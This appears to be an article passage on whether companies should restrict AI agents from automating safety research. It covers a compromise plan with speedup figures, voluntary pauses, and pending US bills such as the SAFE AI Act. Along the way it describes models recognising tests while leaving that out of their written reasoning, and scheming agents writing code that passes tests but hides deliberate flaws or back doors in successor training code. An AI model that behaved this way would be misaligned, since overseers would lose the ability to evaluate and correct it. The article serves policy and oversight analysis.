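When Wiblin asked what AI companies should stop doing, Bengio asked them not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation. Models can often detect tests, so a model that seems honest may only be acting that way for the test. Lermen cites probes of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, which found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. This shows that the model's written reasoning often left out what it had noticed, but not that it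 was hiding a bad goal.

Bengio's request applies to capabilities research as well as safety research, so a company that followed it would slow both. The argument that restricted safety research would fall behind is therefore weak against his full proposal, but much stronger against restricting only a company's safety team while everyone else there uses agents freely.

Wiblin thinks companies will most likely automate their research fully, have AI monitor itself, and feel reassured when it reports no problems. If he is right, an independent check by a system without goals would be particularly valuable. LawZero's guardrail could provide that check even if Scientist AI never became a competitive researcher, though the guardrail would have to understand stronger models' work well enough to judge it.

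### Restricting only the steps that are hard to check

A compromise would be to let agents do work people can check and restrict only the rest. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can test. He would then use this research to improve methods, such as scheming detection, for evaluating conceptual work.

In the 100-day project, agents could propose hypotheses, write the code and run the experiments. People would design the experiments and analyse the data with an assistant that only answers questions, and make the final judgement themselves. With the same invented speeds as before, and experiments that take as long as they would without AI, the project would take

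0.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 20 + 4 + 10 = 38 days

The compromise gives a speedup of 2.6, compared with 3.0 when agents do everything except the final judgement and 1.5 when they only give answers. It keeps most of the speedup because agents still do the coding, which takes people the longest.

No step is completely easy to check. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. Bowkis and colleagues warn that these small decisions can affect the larger judgement about safety. People may also check less carefully once the first few results are right, a habit that Lermen notes is common with other kinds of automation.

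The compromise also protects better against honest mistakes than against sabotage. An agent with a hidden goal could write code that passes every test but contains a deliberate flaw. If sabotage is the main worry, the code that trains and tests the successor needs a restriction too, or at least careful review by people and unrelated models.

### What could slow capabilities research?

In the two-year example, a restricted team would finish at the same level of capabilities as a team with agents if capabilities research averaged no more than 1.75 times its old speed. Capabilities research could continue, but it would have to go slightly slower than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

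Voluntary pauses have been too short to let restricted safety research keep pace. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days, and the company said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Many people in the industry want a coordinated approach, but the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development do not yet exist. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

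Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) suggest starting with American rules. They argue that these rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. How much this would slow them depends on how heavily they rely on American work.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

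Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit inputs such as computing power, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development. Such a ban could also apply to automated alignment research, since the same agents often do both kinds of work.

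The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and were asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help, but the bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

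Even if the bill passed quickly, it might come too late. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a dangerous model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher.

The companies may also resist strict limits. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers is much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

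Bengio also wants international agreements in which countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. A small group of countries could begin, but the agreement would do little to slow the most advanced research unless the leading AI powers joined.

### Does it make sense to restrict safety research alone?

If nothing slows capabilities research, restricting all safety research is hard to justify. The company would learn less about each new model before using it, while unrestricted agents kept writing the code that trains the next one. An agent that wanted to plant a back door could do so in that code, so keeping it off safety research would not make the next model any safer.

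The case for restriction is stronger for assistants that help decide whether a model is safe. If a scheming agent has already tampered with its successor, the people assessing that successor need evidence from another source. A separate team could choose the tests, run some of them itself and ask a system without goals to estimate the risk. This would slow only part of the research, and people would have to make the final judgement anyway.

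The team's safety assessment helps only if the company waits for it before using the model. Waiting only before public release would not be enough, because a model can help build its successor as soon as staff have access to it. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. This would limit how far capabilities research could get ahead of the safety assessment, however slow the assessment was. Without such a rule, a company that waits voluntarily may fall behind competitors that do not.
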